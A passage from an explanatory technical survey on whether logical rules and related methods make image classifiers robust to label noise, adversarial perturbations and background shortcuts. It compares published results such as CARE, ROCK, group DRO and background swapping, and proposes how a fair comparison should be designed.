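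The system had to classify the object in each box and decide, for each pair of boxes, whether one object was part of the other. It used the position of each box and the class scores from Fast R-CNN, an object detector. Donadello and colleagues trained one version on the labels alone and another on the labels plus axioms, which are rules taken to be true. One axiom listed the possible parts of a cat, such as a tail or a muzzle. Others stated that a whole object is never part of another object, and that if x is part of y, then y is not part of x.

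They then corrupted the training data by giving 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the boxes random labels and reversing the part-of label for the same share of pairs. Both versions became less accurate, but the one with axioms lost less accuracy, and the gap widened as the errors increased.

The published chart covers only indoor objects, the group in which the system with axioms had beaten Fast R-CNN on clean data. It scored 0.800 there for naming boxes, compared with 0.756 for Fast R-CNN. (The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect system.) On animals, Fast R-CNN scored 0.05 higher than the system with axioms. Fast R-CNN had probably learned from correct labels. If so, its scores also gave both versions clean information about the corrupted boxes.

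Rules can counter random errors because such errors don't form a pattern. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other 58 labels. Then 60% of the cats still have the label "cat", and each other label appears on less than 1% of them. If a cat's box has the label "bus" but contains a tail and a muzzle, the axiom about the parts of a bus counts against the wrong label.

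In the biased wolf collection, every label is correct, so true rules about parts have no errors to expose.

Random errors can even make the shortcut harder to correct. Suppose an animal's anatomy always matches its true class and the background matches it 95% of the time. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in a two-class task is wrong, anatomy agrees with $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels and the background with $0.95(1-\varepsilon)+0.05\varepsilon$. Anatomy's advantage is therefore $0.05(1-2\varepsilon)$:

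| Wrong labels | Anatomy agrees with the label | Background agrees with the label | Advantage of anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| 10% | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| 40% | 60% | 59% | 1 point |

Some defences against label errors also make shortcuts harder to correct. If a network has learned to detect snow, a correctly labelled husky on snow looks like a labelling mistake. A method that gives less weight to labels that disagree with the network's predictions would therefore discount the pictures that could correct the network.

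### Adversarial attacks on several detectors

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, defend against adversarial attacks by using a probabilistic graphical model, which combines uncertain statements, to connect several predictions through their logical relationships. In their example, a person still recognises an altered stop sign, but a classifier mistakes it for a 45 speed limit sign. A separate detector for octagonal shapes could expose the error.

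Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, explain why rules should make a classifier more robust. An attacker who wants a false "cat" must also fool the detector for "animal", because a rule connects the two. If the attacker fools only the "cat" detector, the contradiction lowers the probability of "cat".

A Markov logic network is one way to do this calculation. It gives each combination $t$ of true and false predicates the probability

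$$P(t)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_f w_f\,f(t)\Big),$$

where $f(t)$ is 1 if the combination satisfies formula $f$ and 0 otherwise, $w_f$ is the formula's weight, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The detectors' outputs enter as formulas with weights of their own. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dolphin so that a detector gives "panda" a probability of 0.90. With a weight of 3 on the rule "a panda is furry", the result depends on the fur detector:

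| | Panda detector | Fur detector | Probability of "panda" with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack fools only the panda detector | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Attack fools both detectors | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The rule corrects the answer only if the fur detector is still right. This makes an attack harder, since the attacker has to fool both detectors with one small change.

In *CARE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) applied this design to larger problems. A main network predicts the class, and other networks predict attributes such as "furry". An exact calculation with a Markov logic network can take exponentially long, so they trained a different kind of network to approximate it in time proportional to the number of rules.

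They measured certified accuracy, which is the share of test items that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change up to a given size would alter the answer. The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no change smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

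can alter it. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is $1.28\,\sigma$. For pictures, the size of a change is its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

| Task | Size of change | Best earlier method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (AwA2) | L2 distance 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
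| Words (Word50) | L2 distance 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | L2 distance 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 altered features | 22.6% | 54.5% |

The gain is largest for words, where the letters and their positions nearly determine the answer, and there is almost none for road signs. According to Zhang and colleagues, adding more networks without rules doesn't produce gains of this size. However, the attribute networks receive information that a plain classifier lacks.

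Rules can also detect an attack without correcting the answer. In *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers that assign several labels to each picture and reject the picture if its labels contradict the rules. Although the training included no examples of attacks, they found that the rules helped to detect them, especially when the attacker didn't know the rules. In *Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks*, Mahmood (2024) presents an attack designed to evade this kind of check by keeping the labels consistent. It uses a graph of label dependencies to find every label that must change with the target.

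### Recognition by parts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, built a classifier called ROCK that cannot name an object without first outlining its parts. A segmentation network assigns each region to a part, such as a bird's head or a cat's leg. A second step checks which parts touch each other, using rules such as "a bird's torso connects to its head and legs". The score for class $c$ is

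$$S_c=\frac{\sum_{r} N_r\,m_r\,P_r}{\sum_{r} N_r},$$

where $m_r$ is 1 if the parts in rule $r$ are connected and 0 otherwise, $P_r$ sums the network's confidence over those parts, and $N_r$ is how often the connection occurs in the training pictures. The class with the highest score wins.

ROCK and simpler versions of it were tested on 8,609 pictures of ten kinds of object from PASCAL-Part. The attacks below changed each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0–255.

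| Version | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with a similar network | 80.0% | 5.4% |
| Outlines of whole objects | 82.2% | 14.4% |
| Outlines of parts | 84.8% | 19.4% |
| Parts and connection rules | 81.1% | 27.5% |
| Parts and weighted connection rules (ROCK) | 80.7% | 28.2% |

Parts and rules both help, but about 60% of the improvement under attack came from the outlines of the parts, before Li and colleagues added any rules. The rules also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about four points. Some of the rules' benefit may come from weaker attacks, because the check for connected parts has no gradient for an attacker to follow. To address this, Li and colleagues tried five attacks designed for ROCK (the table uses the most successful) and others that need no gradients. ROCK outperformed ordinary classifiers under all of them.

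ROCK's lead over ordinary classifiers shrinks when both are trained on attacked pictures. With changes of up to 8 and the strongest training method, ROCK reached 31.7% accuracy, compared with 28.8% for the best ordinary classifier, which used a larger network.

Rules don't improve resistance to attack on every task. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary networks with networks trained through logic programs, using the same image-processing layers for both. For each task, the table uses the logic version with the highest accuracy. Attack strength varied between tasks.

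| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with logic | Accuracy lost to attack, ordinary | Accuracy lost to attack, with logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.5% | 31% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 77.2% | 71.5% | 97% | 97% |
| Leaf species | 86.3% | 85.0% | 60% | 79% |
| Finding a path between dots | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71% | 99% |

Logic helped a great deal with counting, which follows an exact rule. For CIFAR-10, the program identified classes from 11 concepts such as "has wheels", which lowered accuracy and gave no protection against the attack. On the path task, Richards and colleagues plotted the symbols and found a reasoning shortcut. The network switched one dot on and off in the same part of every picture, regardless of where the real dots were. Its accuracy was normal without the attack but fell almost to zero under it.

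### Why resistance to attack doesn't cover a new background

A guarantee against an attacker who can make only small changes doesn't extend to replacing snow with grass, which is a large change. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 1, an L2 distance of 2 allows an average change of about 0.005 per value. That is roughly one step on the usual 0–255 scale, and 2 is the largest distance in the CARE results above. If a new background changes half the values by 0.3 each, the distance is 82, about 41 times as large.

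A rule that connects several detectors relies on at least one of them being right to catch mistakes. This is reasonable to expect when an attacker must fool them all with one tiny change. But if a wolf detector and a tail detector both rely on snow, their mistakes on a picture of a husky on snow agree with each other, so a system that rejects contradictions accepts the picture.

The attribute labels in CARE could cause this problem. They describe whole classes, so every panda counts as furry and every dolphin as not furry. A "fur" detector could match those labels by detecting water, in which case a change of scenery would affect both it and the class detector.

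ROCK might resist a background shortcut better because it has to outline the parts, but Li and colleagues didn't test this. In their design, each class has its own part labels. A version for wolves and huskies would have separate labels for "wolf head" and "husky head", and the network could outline a husky's head perfectly but label it "wolf head" because of the snow. If it also mislabeled the torso and legs this way, all the connection rules for wolves would hold.

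### Group DRO, last-layer retraining and background swapping

The direct way to test whether the rules stopped the classifier from relying on the background is to measure worst-group accuracy on pictures with mismatched backgrounds. The strongest results on Waterbirds come from methods that use no explicit logic, so rule-based methods should be held to the standard of those results.

Group DRO replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

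$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group $g$. In the made-up collection, huskies on snow make up 2.5% of the average loss, but they alone determine the group DRO loss while their loss is the highest. But if all wolves stand on snow and all huskies on grass, there are only two groups, and a snow detector does well on both.

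Last-layer retraining, often called deep feature reweighting (DFR), starts with an ordinary trained network. It freezes every layer except the last, which computes a weighted sum of the network's features, and refits that layer on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. Background features don't predict the class in this set, so they lose most of their weight. The method needs background labels only for the balanced set, but it relies on the earlier layers having learned useful features of the animal.

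Background swapping changes the pictures instead of the loss. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) automated it with AutoBackSwap, described in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. They marked the bird on a coarse 16 × 16 grid in 287 pictures, about 6% of the training set, and trained a small network to find the bird in the rest. Another network fills the hole left by removing the bird. During training, the method pastes each bird, slightly resized, moved or rotated, onto a background from another picture.

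The method chooses a background by picking one of the two classes at random and taking a scene from that class. The bird's own class doesn't affect the choice, so the agreement between class and background falls from 95% to 50% without anyone labelling the scenes as water or land. Like Alavi's edited pictures, this enforces the irrelevance rule through examples.

Roder and Schweighofer compared the methods on Waterbirds with and without the 240 training pictures that have mismatched backgrounds. The last two columns give worst-group accuracy:

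| Method | Labels beyond the class | With mismatched pictures | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | background of every picture | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | backgrounds in a balanced set | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Older method using exact outlines | outline of every bird | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | coarse masks for 287 pictures | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

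Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need counterexamples, and without them they did no better than standard training. Background swapping creates its own counterexamples, so its performance dropped very little when none were provided.

But Waterbirds favours this method because its test pictures are also birds pasted onto backgrounds, so Roder and Schweighofer tested it on two benchmarks of computer-generated pictures. On the first, which shows four kinds of vehicle in four settings, worst-group accuracy was 9.5% with standard training, 4.8% with group DRO and 87.2% with AutoBackSwap. On the hardest version of the second, a dog benchmark called Spawrious, AutoBackSwap reached 64.3%, while CLIP reached 79.9% without any training on the task. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that CLIP benefited from the many dog pictures in its original training data.

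The masks can be imprecise as long as their errors don't remove parts of the bird. Marking every grid square that contained any of the bird barely lowered the score, but marking only the squares the bird filled completely lowered it sharply. Ghitu and colleagues found the same asymmetry for gradient penalties. The choice of filling mattered much less. Using a picture's average colour instead of a generated background lowered the score by only about two points.

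### Above 90% with a fully correlated training set

Zaazou and Thomas also passed 90% without mismatched training pictures, by changing the image embeddings before training the classifier. In CLIP and the newer, similar model SigLIP 2, the embedding of a composite picture is close to the sum of the embeddings of its object and background. Averaging an object's embeddings over many backgrounds should therefore leave the object's contribution plus a background component that is the same for every object.

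They paste each object $x$ onto $K$ random backgrounds $b_k$ and average the embeddings to obtain an anchor:

$$\bar z=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f^*\big(C(x,b_k)\big),\qquad a=\frac{\bar z}{\lVert\bar z\rVert}$$

Here $C$ pastes the object onto the background and $f^*$ is the original image network. The variance of the random part of the background contribution shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. Further training then moves the embedding of the object on any new background towards its anchor. An ordinary linear classifier then learns from the fully biased Waterbirds training set.

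An important control used the same composite pictures and the same amount of computation, but trained the network with ordinary class labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy when every training bird had its usual background:

| Image network | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Trained on the composites with class labels | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| Trained on the composites with anchors | 91.8% | 92.7% |

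Most of the improvement came from the composites, which contain the missing combinations, and the anchors added another 16–20 points. The anchors also have to be meaningful. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two random vectors, one per class, the network still reached 90.2% on composites but only 11.7% on real photographs.

The composites use birds and scenes from the same two collections as Waterbirds, so here too the test images resemble those used to prepare the correction. The method also helped on natural photographs. For two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal, with fully biased training sets, worst-group accuracy rose by more than 10 points over the original networks. For CLIP, it rose by 30 points in telling cars from trucks, although the composites contained no trucks.

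Fifty cut-out objects came within three points of the full result if each appeared on at least 16 backgrounds. Replacing the outlines with rectangular boxes lowered the score to 82.5%. The changed network is worse at recognising backgrounds, and the method can't remove a misleading feature that belongs to the object itself.

### A model of regions and concepts

Concept models are closer to logical rules because they base their answers on named features. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, tested whether it helps to record where each concept appears. Their model uses CLIP to choose concepts that may be present in a picture and two other pretrained networks to find and outline matching regions. A trainable network then scores the concepts in each region. The total score for class $y$ is

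$$\ell_y=\sum_i\alpha_{i,y}\,g_{i,y},$$

where $g_{i,y}$ is the evidence for the class from region $i$ and $\alpha_{i,y}$ the weight of that region. If the bird and the water are in separate regions, training can give the water a low weight. The model uses no logical rules, and its loss uses no background labels.

They also built a benchmark with two classes of dog, companion and working. In training, 90% of companion dogs appear on snow and 90% of working dogs in a jungle.

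| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Dogs, average | Dogs, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 98.6% | 75.6% |
| Label-free concept model (whole image) | 81.8% | 54.6% | 94.7% | 46.7% |
| Post-hoc concept model (whole image) | 80.6% | 57.9% | 91.2% | 19.3% |
| Concept-map model | 78.9% | 65.1% | – | – |
| Region-and-concept model | 85.7% | 72.0% | 97.7% | 87.4% |
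| Group DRO | 96.0% | 86.0% | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 94.2% | 92.9% | – | – |

The two concept models that use whole images did worse than standard training on both benchmarks, and much worse on the dog benchmark. Eisenberg and colleagues attribute this to the background remaining in the concept scores. Naming the features therefore doesn't prevent a shortcut. The region-and-concept model was the best of the concept models, but on Waterbirds it scored 14 points below group DRO and 21 below last-layer retraining.

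Further tests indicate that the named concepts contributed little to the classifier's robustness. In a version with a different image network, the full model's worst-group accuracy was 71.3%. It was 68.7% when the model treated the whole picture as one region, and 72.0% without the loss that ties the concept scores to their names. Using separate regions therefore helped somewhat, while the names mainly make the answers easier to explain.

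The model still used the background. On 1,000 test pictures, restricting the input to the bird raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1%. A model that ignored the background would have gained little from this.

### What a fair test of rules would hold equal

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. Standard training on Waterbirds reached 60.0% in Eisenberg and colleagues' comparison and 74.9% in Roder and Schweighofer's, both with ResNet-50. The region-and-concept model's 72.0% is above the first baseline and below the second. CLIP without further training scored 31.5% in Roder and Schweighofer's tests and 51.3% in Zaazou and Thomas's.

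The results for rule-based correction have similar problems. Ghosh and colleagues' 94.4% on Waterbirds came from normalisation layers rather than the rules. The feedback on CLEVR-Hans included the class definitions, and the tests of NeSyBiCor didn't change the backgrounds. A fair test would give every method the same annotations, pretrained network and knowledge of the shortcut.

A fair comparison gives each method the same hours of annotation rather than the same number of annotated pictures. Outlining the parts of an animal takes about five minutes. If recording its background takes five seconds, 24 hours gives either 288 pictures with part outlines or more than 17,000 with background labels. At that rate, labelling all 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures for group DRO would take less than seven hours. A rule about parts that needs 24 hours of outlining should therefore be compared with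 group DRO trained on a larger set of pictures.

A pretrained network and the tools that find the parts may already have been trained on many images of wolves on grass. If the rule-based method uses CLIP and the baseline doesn't, some of the difference between them is due to CLIP. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training all their main models from scratch. Richards and colleagues avoided it by using the same image-processing layers in the models they compared.

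Information about the shortcut can reach a method through the validation set as well as through the training labels, masks or rules. Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training nearly every method, so that the stopping point wouldn't depend on background labels. This may be why group DRO scored 82.2% in their tests and 86.0% in the other comparison. If one method's settings are tuned on pictures of huskies on snow, the other methods should be tuned on the same pictures, with the same number of attempts.

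For the wolf classifier, six training runs with the same network and photographs would separate the effect of the rules from that of the extra information:

| Training run | Part outlines | Background masks | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | no | none |
| Part detection as an extra task | yes | no | none |
| Parts with an uninformative rule | yes | no | wolves and huskies have muzzles |
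| Parts with an informative rule | yes | no | wolves' tails hang, huskies' tails curl |
| Background swapping | no | yes | none |
| Background penalty | no | yes | snow must not affect the decision |

The effect of the tail rule is how much it changes the results compared with part detection alone, rather than with standard training. The muzzle rule adds a penalty of the same form but can't separate the two animals, so it shows whether any extra penalty would have helped. Comparing the background penalty with swapping shows whether the masks help more when used for a penalty or for making new pictures.

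Each run should be done twice, once with a few mismatched training pictures and once with none, because last-layer retraining fell from second place to last between those two conditions. The test pictures should include natural photographs, on which background swapping has no built-in advantage. Each condition also needs several repetitions, because with 600 pictures in the worst group and accuracy near 90%, two classifiers can differ by about three points by chance.

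Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, call for tests of how the benefits of encoded knowledge depend on whether that knowledge is still true in the new setting. In the wolf example, this means counting how many of the mismatched test pictures violate the tail rule, using tail labels from people rather than the network's own tail scores.
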